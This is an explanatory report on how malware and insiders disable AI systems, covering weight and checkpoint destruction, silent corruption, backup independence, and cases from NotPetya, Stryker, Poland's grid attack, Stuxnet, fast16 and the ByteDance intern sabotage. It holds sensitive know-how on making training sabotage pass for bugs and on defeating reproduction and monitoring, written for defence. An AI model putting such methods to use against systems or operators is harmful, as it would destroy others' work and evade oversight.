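# Malicious software that disables AI systems: cases, mechanisms and defences

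## What must be destroyed to disable an AI system

Malicious software, or malware, is software planted in a computer system to do harm. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it by its effect on a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A thief who copies an AI model breaches confidentiality but leaves the owner with a working model. Software that disables an AI system attacks its integrity, so that it gives wrong results, or its availability, so that it gives none.

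Here, an AI system means a set of files and the machines, programs and accounts needed to use them. The central files are the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), divides a data centre into four zones. The computing zone contains the accelerators, specialised chips such as GPUs that do the arithmetic. The storage zone holds datasets, models and databases, the access zone receives users' requests, and the management zone handles configuration, identity and monitoring. Damage to any zone can stop the service, and undoing it can take from minutes to months.

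### Names for malicious software

The usual names for malicious software overlap because some describe how it spreads and others describe what it does on arrival. According to NIST's *virus* entry, a virus modifies other programs to include a copy of itself and runs when an infected program runs. A worm is a complete program that copies itself between machines or software packages without a person's help. According to IEEE's *Worm* page, the difference is that only a virus needs a host file. A worm can do damage even if it contains no destructive code, because enough copies will overload a network. One definition in IADC Lexicon's *Worm* entry, taken from an industrial-control standard, allows for worms that consume computing resources destructively.

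More often the harm comes from the payload, the part of malicious software written to do damage, rather than from the part that spreads it. A wiper's payload is designed to destroy data beyond recovery. Ransomware encrypts data so that its operators can demand payment for the key, and one strain, ENCFORGE, targets AI model files in particular.

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or updates that they trust and install themselves. US-CERT's *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* describes the program or patch as compromised before it enters the customer's network, which is why guarding the network is little help and why one compromised release can affect everyone who uses the product. The definition in NIST's *supply chain attack* entry covers disrupting or manipulating a system's operations, as well as theft, at any point in the system's life. So a single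 attack can fit several of these categories. For example, a worm can arrive through a supply chain and carry a wiper.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes how attackers uploaded a package named "torchtriton" to Python's public index in December 2022. The nightly builds of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, depended on a component with the same name. When both were available, the standard installer downloaded the public one. The fake package collected user names, system settings and files from the home directory, and sent them out. It disabled nothing, but code that can read a developer's home directory can usually delete it as well.

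### Destroy, corrupt, deny

Attacks that disable an AI system can be classified by what remains when they stop. A destructive attack removes something the system needs, such as the weights, so the operator has to find another copy or make a new one. A denial attack leaves the files intact but blocks something else the system depends on, and the system can run again once the block is lifted. Ransomware fits neither category neatly, because it counts as denial if the operator gets the key and as destruction otherwise.

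Corruption alters a system's files without removing them. The worst form is silent corruption, which spoils the results without any visible failure. An operator who finds an empty disk knows right away to restore it, but one with a silently corrupted model may make decisions based on bad output for weeks before noticing the problem. The operator then has to find a copy from before the change.

Smith and Ingram list slowing an AI system down, flooding its output with false positives and lowering its accuracy as attackers' aims. These aims fit corruption and denial better than the usual picture of a break-in. Smith and Ingram also argue that ordinary intrusion is often a more practical way to achieve them than the mathematical attacks that fill the academic literature, in which researchers compute tiny changes to an input that make a model misread it. Their argument assumes that the attacker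 already has access to the system, which is a big assumption. Given that access, the argument seems right to me, because someone who can edit the weights file has little need to craft a deceptive input.

*Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read: "That's a big assumption, but given such access the argument holds: someone who can edit the weights file has little need to craft a clever input."*

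Wrong results don't prove sabotage, because defective chips can pass factory tests and then produce incorrect arithmetic, as Guo and Tomlinson note. They also describe how attackers can deny service by sending requests that require unusually heavy computation, interrupting the live data that some models train on, or attacking a site's power and cooling.

### What stops, and what brings it back

| Part | What stops without it | Way back |
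|---|---|---|
| Model weights | All answers, once the running copies shut down | Copy; failing that, retrain |
| Checkpoints (saved states of a model in training) and optimizer state | The unfinished training run | Copy; failing that, repeat the lost training |
| Training data | Future training; a finished model still works | Copy, or collect again where possible |
| Vector index (a searchable store of documents in numerical form) | Look-ups in those documents | Copy, or rebuild from the documents |
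| Code and libraries | New jobs and repairs | Copy from repositories |
| Scheduler (software that assigns jobs to machines) | New jobs; running ones may continue | Reinstall and restore settings |
| Serving machines | Users' access | Rebuild, rent or buy |
| Accelerators | Training and most large-model serving | Rent or buy |
| Credentials | Operators' control of the rest | Reissue; a lost encryption key may have no substitute |
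| Power and cooling | The whole site | Repair, or move the work |

During training, a procedure called the optimizer adjusts each weight. Common optimizers keep running averages of past adjustments, which are part of the optimizer state. A finished model can answer questions without this state, but *DataStates-LLM*, a 2026 paper on checkpointing, treats it as essential for restarting the training of a half-trained model. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), leaving it out can cause large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes.

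An operator might notice the loss of training data last, since the finished model keeps working without it. Guo and Tomlinson stress that good data is costly to collect and maintain. A public web page may have changed since it was first downloaded, and a hospital may not hand over the same records twice. A vector index is easier to rebuild, provided that the original documents and the model that converted them into vectors survive.

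Machines can in principle be replaced. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes checkpoints that don't depend on how engineers divided the model among chips, so a training run can resume on a different arrangement of hardware. Reinstalling software on the old machines is less certain to work. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious code in firmware, the built-in software beneath the operating system, can survive a reinstallation and even a new disk.

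Unlike a website, a large training run can also stall when a single machine fails. MLCommons, an industry body that runs AI benchmarks, explains that the machines in a typical run must all finish a step before any can start the next. Meta had 419 failures in 54 days while training its Llama 3 models on 16,000 accelerators. Operators save checkpoints often for this reason, but they developed the practice to recover from accidents, and an attacker could deliberately destroy the checkpoints too.

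An intruder with the right credentials can disable an AI system through its control plane, the management software and accounts that can create, change or delete many machines and data stores at once. Deleting a storage account may take one command and looks like ordinary administration, whereas overwriting a very large file takes time.

### How large the files are

A weight in the common 16-bit format takes 2 bytes. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, count another 12 bytes per weight for a model in training: a more precise master copy of the weight and two running averages, at 4 bytes each. For a model with a trillion weights, or parameters, that gives:

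- Weights alone: 10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 TB
- Weights and optimizer state: 10¹² × 14 bytes = 14 TB

The ratio of seven agrees with *LLMTailor*, which puts a checkpoint at no less than seven times the size of the 16-bit model. MLCommons' benchmark figures are also close. Its trillion-parameter checkpoint takes 15 TB, with 13.2 TB for optimizer state and 1.8 TB for the model. However, its *Benchmark Suite Results* page gives 18 TB for the same scale, so 14 bytes per parameter is a rule of thumb.

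At 10 GB/s, storage delivers 2 TB in 200 seconds and 14 TB in about 23 minutes. Specialised systems are much faster. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* reports a vendor's audited result in which a simulated checkpoint for a 1.25-trillion-parameter model took 28.99 seconds to read back.

The 200 seconds covers reading one copy, not rebuilding the machines or checking the file. If a service runs 100 copies of the model and each reads 2 TB from the same 10 GB/s store, loading them all takes 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. The machines can shorten this by passing the file among themselves.

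Restoring a model's weights from a copy is much faster than retraining it. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, so at two bytes each its weights take up about 810 GB, which can be read in 81 seconds at 10 GB/s. By comparison, 54 days of training the model on 16,000 accelerators took 864,000 accelerator-days. An attacker who wants to do lasting damage therefore has to leave no usable copy of the weights.

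### Every copy of a set of files

Deleting an AI model means reaching every usable copy of its files, and a model in service tends to have many. These include the master copy in storage and its backups. Each group of serving machines also loads the weights into accelerator memory, so it can keep answering requests after the disk copy is gone, at least until a restart. Engineers may also have made compressed versions for smaller devices. Smith and Ingram describe the usual method, which stores each number less precisely. The compressed model is slightly less accurate but still works.

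Destroying every copy of a model is nearly impossible once its developer has published the weights, because anyone may have downloaded them and no list of the copies exists. Malware could still take down one company's service built on such a model, but the company could download the weights again from another source.

However, a backup has to be complete. Large checkpoints consist of many pieces, because each process in the training run saves its own share. MLCommons' trillion-parameter test uses 1,024 processes, each writing at least one file. If each of 1,024 files had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being missing, the chance that at least one was missing would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%. An attacker has to reach every copy but only needs to erase part of each.

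The value of extra copies depends on whether they fail independently. If three complete copies each have a 0.1 probability of being lost (an illustrative figure) and the losses are independent, the probability of losing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If all three are instead under one administrator account, and an attacker has a 0.1 probability of gaining access to that account and using it to delete them, the probability of losing all three is 0.1, which is a hundred times higher. A fourth copy under the same account would not lower it.

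Copies usually face both kinds of risk. If *c* is the chance of an event that destroys every copy and *p* is each copy's separate chance of loss, the chance of losing all three is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*³. With *p* at 0.1 and *c* at 0.01, the result is about 0.011. The shared event accounts for about ten-elevenths of that risk, although it is only a tenth as likely as the separate loss of any given copy.

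Engineers knowingly accept such shared weaknesses when the benefits outweigh the risk. Han and colleagues keep one copy of a checkpoint in a machine's own memory and a second in another machine's memory in the same rack, because copying within a rack is fast and whole-rack failures are rare. A power or cooling fault in the rack erases both, so their system relies on a third copy in remote storage. This design is sound against rack faults, but against an intruder, the distance to the remote store matters less than who can log in to it. In the earlier example of three copies, moving one beyond the shared account's reach cuts the chance of total loss from 0.1 to 0.01.

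## NotPetya at Maersk: recovery from one surviving copy

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya shut down the computers of A.P. Møller-Maersk, a Danish company with nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. Maersk had backups of almost all its servers, but it nearly lost the ability to use them because they depended on one set of records, and NotPetya destroyed all but one of Maersk's roughly 150 copies of it. Maersk wasn't running a large AI model, but a single attack can also destroy many copies of a model's weights.

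### From an accounting program to the whole network

NotPetya arrived through a supply chain, spread as a worm and carried a wiper. The attackers hijacked updates to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, so its users installed the malware themselves. ESET, a security company, attributes NotPetya to Sandworm, a group that analysts commonly identify with a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

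From there, NotPetya spread across networks using two existing tools, according to a case study by Columbia SIPA (2022). EternalBlue, stolen from the US National Security Agency, exploited a flaw in Windows. Mimikatz, created by a French researcher in 2011, extracts passwords from a computer's memory.

Microsoft had released a patch for the Windows flaw months earlier, so EternalBlue worked only on machines without the patch. But as SmarterMSP notes, stolen passwords put patched machines at risk too. If a company had patched 999 of its 1,000 machines and an administrator had recently logged in to the last one, NotPetya could enter that machine through the flaw, take the administrator's password from memory and use it to log in to the other 999.

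NotPetya encrypted data on each infected machine and demanded payment, so it looked like ransomware. In effect it was a wiper, because nobody could undo the encryption, even if the victim paid. Victims could recover their data only from copies that the malware had not reached.

### What Maersk lost and rebuilt

Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the company had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. According to Supply Chain Dive, he estimated that such a job would normally take at least six months.

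Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* gives larger numbers, with over 60,000 infected PCs and five weeks of rebuilding. The consultancy sent more than 130 people to help. Perhaps Maersk had its essential systems running after ten days and finished rebuilding after five weeks. Neither account is neutral, because Snabe was praising his staff's "heroic effort" and Deloitte was advertising its own work.

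Estimates of the cost are closer together. Maersk forecast losses of $200 million to $300 million in its second-quarter results for 2017, according to Security Affairs' *Maersk chair revealed its company reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 Servers*. ITPro reports at least $250 million, and Deloitte mentions $300 million in lost revenue. Snabe said that shipping volume fell by only 20% during the rebuilding, while Maersk worked essentially without IT.

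### The server in Ghana

The best account of the recovery is WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018), by Andy Greenberg. Staff at a recovery centre in Maidenhead, near London, soon found backups of almost every individual server, made three to seven days before the attack, according to a passage from the article reproduced in *sobering account of the notpetya cyberattack* (2018). Maersk could have tolerated losing a week of data, but nobody could find a backup of the domain controllers, the servers that hold a Windows network's list of users and machines and control who may use what. Without them, a restored server could not check who was allowed to log in.

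Maersk had about 150 domain controllers around the world and synchronised their data so that any one could replace the others. Nobody had planned for losing all of them at once (Bekker, 2018). One employee remembered thinking that without the controllers, "we can't recover anything." After calling hundreds of administrators, the recovery team found one surviving controller in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office offline before NotPetya struck.

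The data then had to get to England, but it came to several hundred gigabytes, and sending it over the Ghana office's connection would have taken days. According to Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018), nobody in the Ghana office had a British visa, so one employee carried the hard drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague at the airport. The colleague then flew six and a half hours to London.

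The employee was probably overstating the problem. Administrators can set up a new domain from nothing, but Maersk's would have had to re-create the users, machines and permissions of a company operating in more than 120 countries. That might have taken weeks or months, and the server backups would have been much less useful in the meantime.

### Why replication is not backup

Replication keeps several copies of data the same by passing each change on to all of them. A backup preserves an earlier state of the data and should be stored where an attacker on the live system can't reach it. Maersk's synchronised controllers protected well against a broken disk or a fire in one office, because the others could carry on without interruption, which a week-old backup wouldn't allow.

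Replication has two weaknesses against an attacker. It can spread damage, because when someone deletes a user's account on one domain controller, synchronisation deletes it on the rest. It also requires the copies to be online and connected, which gives malware a route to each of them. NotPetya seems to have attacked the controllers directly over the network, without relying on synchronisation. The same malware could run on all 150 controllers, so adding another 150 would have made little difference.

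The domain controller in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline, so it received neither the latest updates from the other controllers nor NotPetya. Maersk had no plan that would have produced such a copy. An immutable backup, which no administrator can alter or delete before a set date, provides similar protection without relying on an accident.

### Stryker: the company's own wipe command

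On 11 March 2026, attackers erased computers and phones across Stryker, a US medical technology company, apparently without using a wiper. A source told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the attackers had used Microsoft Intune, a service that IT departments use to manage employees' devices. Intune includes a remote wipe command for cases such as a lost laptop. An unnamed employee said that the attack also erased personal phones that had Microsoft Outlook on them.

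SOCRadar cites a report that the attackers wiped nearly 80,000 Stryker devices in three hours. They had reportedly taken over an administrator's account and created a new one with the highest level of access. SOCRadar cautioned that Stryker had not confirmed this sequence, but Paubox says the investigation later confirmed it.

According to Arctic Wolf, Stryker told US regulators that it had no indication of ransomware or malware. But Paubox mentions a malicious file that helped the attackers hide their commands, though it couldn't spread. The attackers did the wiping with an ordinary function of legitimate software, so a virus scanner would have had no wiper to detect.

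Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) reported that the attack crippled Stryker's global operations. Handala, a pro-Iranian group, claimed responsibility. Paganini (2026) reported in *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* that electronic ordering was still offline six days later and customers had to order through sales representatives. Stryker's medical devices were unaffected.

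### Poland: a wiper that mostly failed

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant with nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

The first signs of an intruder at the large heat and power plant date from March 2025, nine months before the attack, although CERT Polska couldn't confirm that the same people were responsible throughout. By December the attackers controlled privileged accounts on the plant's Windows network. They put a wiper called DynoWiper in a shared folder and ran it through Group Policy, the Windows feature that lets administrators apply settings to every machine from a domain controller. They thus distributed their wiper through the same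 type of server that NotPetya had destroyed at Maersk.

DynoWiper writes 16 random bytes at up to 4,096 places in each file and later deletes the file. It overwrites at most 64 KB per file, however large the file is, so an operator can't count on very large files, such as model weights, taking a long time to destroy.

Antivirus software did not detect DynoWiper, but another security program had placed decoy files on the machines and raised an alarm when the contents of those files began to change. The program stopped the overwriting on more than 100 machines where DynoWiper was already running. The attackers tried modified versions the same day, and ESET, whose product was on the machines, thinks those probably failed too.

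The attackers also used a remote console to boot a server from their own small operating system, then overwrote parts of its disks. Security software installed in a server's usual operating system can't intervene while that system isn't running.

The wind and solar farms suffered more damage, most of which was not caused by DynoWiper. The attackers logged in to industrial controllers with default passwords, then installed corrupted firmware or deleted system files. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity.

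CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes another attack that day, on a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers stopped a steam turbine by switching off its controllers and locking them with a password. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, so the outage was short and customers kept their heating. However, the reset erased the controllers' logs. Staff also started the recovery while the attackers were still in the network and could have attacked the restored machines again.

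Investigators disagree about who was responsible. ESET attributes DynoWiper to Sandworm with medium confidence, because the code and its distribution resemble the group's earlier work. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* attributes the attack with moderate confidence to ELECTRUM, which overlaps with Sandworm. CERT Polska found the similarities in the code too general to identify the attacker, but it matched the servers and routers used in the attack to those of a group called Static Tundra. IBTimes UK's *Russia Accused of Plotting Winter Blackout for 500,000 Europeans* describes that group as linked to the FSB, Russia's security service. SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026) reports that the UK and the EU formally blamed the FSB's Centre 16 in July 2026.

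ESET suggests that one group may have broken in and then handed over to Sandworm for the wiping. But CERT Polska found that Static Tundra's infrastructure was used both to break in and to deploy the wiper, which makes a complete handover less likely. The published evidence seems to point more strongly to the FSB.

### An AI company with one control plane

If an AI company runs all its clusters from one control plane, an intruder who takes it over could delete the copies of the weights in every cluster, just as if they were all under one administrator account. Stryker's experience suggests that this could take hours or less. Separating the clusters' networks would help against a worm like NotPetya, but not against an intruder who can send commands to every cluster from the control plane.

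Maersk's missing domain controllers also have a likely equivalent at an AI company. The company might keep an offline copy of its weights but store the decryption key, or the accounts needed to fetch the copy, in the system that the attacker erases. It can find out in advance whether the backup would work by trying to restore the model without using anything from the live control plane.

Maersk's transport problem would be worse for an AI model because the files are larger. Sending 2 TB of weights over the same assumed 10-megabit connection would take about 18.5 days. An offline copy is therefore much more useful if it is close to machines that can run the model, or on a drive that someone can carry to them.

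NotPetya is a poor guide to how an attack on an AI cluster would spread, because it relied on a flaw in Windows and large AI clusters generally run Linux. But Linux offers limited protection, since the attackers in Poland also deleted the files on Linux-based controllers. Staff laptops and office accounts may also run on Windows, and could hold passwords for the clusters.

In some respects an AI company would recover more easily than Maersk. The weights of a finished model don't change, so a year-old copy is as good as a new one. Machines that serve the same model are also largely interchangeable, whereas Maersk had to restore 2,500 different applications. An unfinished training run is more like Maersk's business data, because it changes constantly. If a company training on 16,000 accelerators had to return to a week-old checkpoint, it would lose 112,000 accelerator-days of work.

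Maersk could also keep most of its cargo moving without computers, and Stryker could take orders through its sales staff. A company that sells access to an AI model has no manual substitute for the model, so its customers get no answers until it has restored the weights and the machines that run them.

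## Stuxnet, fast16 and ByteDance: sabotage that looks like ordinary error

The damage at Maersk, Stryker and the Polish plants was obvious, so staff could start repairs straight away. An attacker who wants to delay a project for months or years may do better by making the damage look like an ordinary fault. The victims then search for a bug, replace working parts or redesign something that was already right, while the attacker can keep spoiling the results.

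### Stuxnet's false readings

The journalist Kim Zetter writes in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that the US and Israel created Stuxnet to sabotage the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. A centrifuge has to spin very fast to separate uranium gas, but its speed must stay within certain limits. Stuxnet raised the pressure inside the centrifuges and spun them at unsafe speeds, while the operators' screens showed everything running normally.

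A Dutch mole installed Stuxnet in Iran in autumn 2007, and nobody detected it for three years. Its makers chose to damage the centrifuges gradually rather than wreck them all at once, to keep engineers from finding the cause. They wanted to slow enrichment long enough to get Iran back to negotiations.

Stuxnet was discovered only after it spread beyond the enrichment plant at Natanz and crashed computers elsewhere. Zetter notes that it kept doing harm after its discovery, because Iranian engineers no longer trusted their equipment. The owner of a sabotaged AI model would have a similar problem, since finding one altered file would not show that the others were intact.

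### fast16: altering the calculation itself

Stuxnet displayed false readings, but a separate sensor could have measured the centrifuges' true speed. Malware called fast16, which dates from 2005, tampered with computer simulations. The only record of what happens in a simulation is the program's own output, so the engineers had no sensor to check it against.

*fast16* (2026), published in April by the security company SentinelOne, was the first public analysis of the malware. The name had been public since 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked tools belonging to the US National Security Agency. The leak included a list of drivers that NSA operators might find on a target's computer, with advice on which to leave alone. The entry for fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on". In October 2017, someone uploaded a sample to VirusTotal, a site that scans files with many antivirus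 programs. Years later, only one of those programs flagged it as malicious, and with limited confidence.

fast16 has two main parts. The carrier spreads it by copying itself over Windows file shares to other machines, relying on default or weak administrator passwords. Before installing itself, the carrier looks for common security products and stops if it finds one. Most worms of the time spread as far as they could, but this one stays within the local network, according to Symantec's *Fast16*, a follow-up analysis from May 2026.

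The carrier also installs a driver, a component that runs inside the operating system, between the disk and every program that reads from it. When a user opens a program, the driver inspects the code as it loads into memory and can change it. The program's file on the disk stays the same, so reinstalling the simulation software would probably not have helped.

The driver examines only programs built with Intel's compiler (the tool that turned their source code into a program) and compares them with 101 rules. Each rule pairs a pattern of bytes with an action to take when the driver finds that pattern. Most of the patterns match ordinary instructions that let the malware take control of what the program does next. But one block of inserted code does precise arithmetic, rescaling the numbers in three arrays, or lists, that the program passes to it.

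SentinelOne ran the patterns against a large collection of software from the period to find out which programs the driver searched for. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns, and they were specialist tools for engineering and physics. The strongest candidates were LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese suite for designing buildings; and MOHID, a Portuguese model of coasts and seas.

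Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis from the same month, found that the inserted arithmetic does nothing until some quantity in the simulation grows to five times its starting value. After that, it leaves low inputs unchanged and replaces high ones with a fixed value, while those in between fall along a straight line. The analysis couldn't determine what the inputs represented, but the settings included the numbers 48 and 60 and a reference value of 19.

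Symantec found that the inputs were densities, in grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19. It can pass 30 only under the shock of an implosion, in which high explosives squeeze a uranium core until a nuclear chain reaction can start. fast16 did not change the results below 30. Symantec also confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and identified a similar program, AUTODYN, as another.

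In one of the three forms of tampering that Symantec describes, the malware lowers the stress values that represent pressure inside the material. The reduction starts at a density of 30 and follows a straight line that would reach 1% of the true value at 60. If ρ is the density, the multiplier is:

m = 1 − 0.99 × (ρ − 30) / 30

At a density of 31, the multiplier is 0.967, so the value is about 3% too low. At 33 it is 0.901, or about 10% too low. The error grows from zero, so a graph of the results has no sudden jump that would reveal it. An engineer who tested the software on a simulated car crash would have found nothing wrong, because no material in a car crash gets near these densities.

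### Why a second computer would have agreed

An engineer who doubts a result can repeat the calculation on another machine. SentinelOne argues that a check on a separate system would have defeated fast16, and that this is why the attackers used a worm to spread their driver. The worm installed the driver on neighbouring machines, so a second calculation there would have given the same wrong answer. Changing programs might not have helped either, since fast16 could tamper with both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN.

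A simple calculation shows how little a neighbouring machine's agreement is worth. Suppose that an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that malware has altered a result. Suppose also that two clean machines always agree, and that a clean machine always disagrees with an infected one. If the first machine is infected, a neighbour on the same network has a 95% chance of carrying the same malware, while a properly separate machine has a 1% chance. (All these figures are illustrative.) If the second machine gives the same answer, the remaining chance of tampering is:

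- Neighbouring machine: (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99) ≈ 0.95%
- Separate machine: (0.01 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99) ≈ 0.01%

The check on the neighbouring machine probably feels reassuring, but it barely changes the engineer's estimate of the chance of tampering, while the check on the separate machine cuts that estimate about a hundredfold.

As with backups, a second machine isn't separate from the first if the same administrator password opens both, however far apart they are. It needs its own accounts and a copy of the software that never passed through the first network. It also needs input data that the attacker couldn't have changed, because two uncompromised machines will produce the same wrong answer from the same bad data.

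Engineers can also check a simulation against a physical experiment. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zetter that he believes Iran's weapons research continued after 2003 on a reduced scale, with simulations but no explosive tests. If he is right, Iran's engineers had few new measurements to compare with the output. But as Symantec points out, fast16 altered only some values, so an expert might still have noticed that related values were inconsistent.

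### What the code shows and what analysts infer

The code shows which programs fast16 changed, how it spread and when the tampering began, but not who wrote it or whom it harmed. None of these analyses identifies an infected machine.

The leaked list is the main evidence of origin. It suggests that the NSA knew about fast16 and didn't want its own operators to interfere with it, which fits either an American tool or an ally's. Zetter names the US, Israel or another ally as the likely author. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) says in *Fast16 Malware* that it is probably American.

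The case for Iran as the target is stronger, though still circumstantial. Albright says academic publications show that both programs were in use there at the time, and he thinks the timing, the focus on uranium and the access the attackers needed also point to Iran. He can't rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. US intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, two years before the date in the code, although Israeli and German agencies believed the work resumed in 2005.

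Analysts don't agree on what the victims would have seen. In Zetter's account, the pressure looked too low, so engineers would have thought a working design had failed. Albright says a change of 1% to 5% wouldn't have looked unusual, and that the engineers might have wasted months adding explosives or adjusting their equations. Before the May findings, Reversemode had guessed the opposite, that a material would seem stronger than it was.

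In Symantec's own test, the tampering made the simulated uranium compress more than it should have. This makes sense if the program uses the lowered pressure in its next step, because a material that pushes back less is easier to squeeze. An engineer would then have seen too much compression and too little pressure. Symantec leaves open whether the victims saw a false failure, a false success or just strange results.

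Somebody may have noticed a problem. The rules fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different version of the simulation software, and the attackers seem to have added rules for an older version after those for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers had gone back to the older version when their results looked wrong, and that the attackers followed them. The evidence is thin, but if Symantec is right, the engineers blamed the software update and never suspected an attack, and the attackers kept learning which version the engineers were using.

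The date of fast16 matters less than the headlines suggest. SentinelOne dates it to at least five years before Stuxnet, presumably counting to Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. Zetter treats the two as contemporaries because Stuxnet's makers had already registered internet domains for it in November 2005.

### ByteDance and its intern

The closest known case in AI involved an insider with much cruder aims. In October 2024, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who had "maliciously interfered" with AI training (Fortune, 2024). The intern was Tian Keyu, a Peking University student on a team developing technology for ByteDance's commercial products.

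The first reports, in messages on WeChat, claimed that the interference had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars, according to TechNode (2024). ByteDance called these figures greatly exaggerated. It said the interference had affected only research tasks within one team, not the company's online services or main large models, according to 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*, a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

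ByteDance's internal notice of November 2024 dated the sabotage to June to July and attributed it to anger over how the team shared its resources. The notice appears in *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). A ByteDance insider told the site that the company at first left discipline to Tian's university, but went to court after he repeatedly blamed another intern and complained to the police about rumours. ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages and a public apology.

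On a podcast in October 2026, Tian said that another intern had been taking people's computing resources and stopping their programs, and that complaints to the team's leader had achieved nothing. He said he had GPT write a program that stopped or stalled that intern's jobs, and used it about five times over about ten days. He admitted that this was wrong and had wasted his colleagues' time, but denied "poisoning" anything.

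The trial court found that Tian had broken his contract and awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan. It rejected the company's claims for 8 million yuan and an apology, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Reports differ on whether the 500,000 yuan included Tian's intern wages or he lost those as well. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in mid-October 2026. The finding of breach is compatible with Tian's version, because stopping a colleague's jobs without permission would presumably also break an intern's contract.

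### How the faults passed for bugs

On the day the podcast came out, former colleagues published a much more serious account, accusing Tian of sabotaging two projects from March to the end of July 2024. Several signed it by name, including leading contributors to both projects. But it is one side of a legal dispute, and Tian had not publicly answered its details when *双面田柯宇* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), described them.

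The first project, LlamaGen, was a small image-generation experiment that used fewer than 100 GPUs. From mid-March, its images came out as blotches and noise. The former colleagues say that someone had corrupted the stored training text while keeping its usual summary statistics normal. The automatic monitors raised no alarm, but the images scored very badly for quality. The project's lead, Sun Peize, spent weeks adjusting settings and checking for faulty storage. Training recovered once he bypassed the shared disk, downloaded a clean copy of the original files from outside the company and locked it against changes.

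That clean download worked as a check on an independent system, although Sun apparently saw it as a way around a bad disk. It fixed the problem without revealing the cause, and the team found the altered code only months later.

The second project, Goku, generated video and was far larger, with about 100 machines working together. At first, training stopped every two or three days. Later it ran for only two or three hours after each restart. Sometimes one machine produced absurd numbers while the others ran normally, but when engineers removed it and tested it alone, it worked perfectly. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took shifts around the clock and held two emergency meetings a day.

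Breakdowns are normal in large training runs, so the team had good reason to suspect the hardware. Meta's 419 failures in 54 days on 16,000 accelerators amount to one for every 2,062 accelerator-days. If Goku's 100 machines held eight accelerators each, which is a common arrangement, Meta's rate would produce a failure about every 2.6 days:

2,062 / (100 × 8) ≈ 2.6 days

The early interruptions were therefore normal. A failure every two to three hours is about 20 to 30 times that rate. The comparison is rough, since a new project's code crashes more often than a mature one's, but an increase that large is a good reason to look for tampering as well as faulty parts.

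Engineers usually trace an intermittent fault by repeating the run exactly. According to 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), the former colleagues say that altered code changed the order of the training data each time, so engineers couldn't replay a failure. They also say that other changes made the model's adjustments much larger than the logs showed. If this is true, the engineers were relying on inaccurate logs to find the fault, much as Stuxnet's victims relied on false readings.

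The former colleagues also say that Tian attended the daily meetings about the faults and so knew which explanation the team would test next. ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs* translated an anonymous accusation that circulated in 2024 and made the same claim. A team that suspects sabotage may therefore need to move part of its investigation to a smaller group, with accounts that ordinary team members can't read.

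The search ended on 30 July. An engineer examining one troublesome machine found unexplained changes in its copy of PyTorch, and login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owners had logged in. The next day, according to the document, the team found files for disrupting training in Tian's personal directory. The login records are the most useful part of this account for other companies, because they can show who used a machine even when nobody can reproduce the fault.

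In September 2024, an engineer at another Beijing company deleted about 89 TB of his employer's AI data outright, and maintenance staff noticed after 17 hours, according to 星島頭條's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026). He went to prison for five years and ten months. The interference at ByteDance lasted more than four months according to the former colleagues, and about ten days according to Tian.

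### How much training noise can hide

The ByteDance case only partly resembles Stuxnet and fast16. Natanz's operators saw normal readings, whereas ByteDance's Goku team knew its training was failing but didn't know why. Hiding the cause is still useful to a saboteur, because hundreds of accelerators can sit idle while engineers look in the wrong place.

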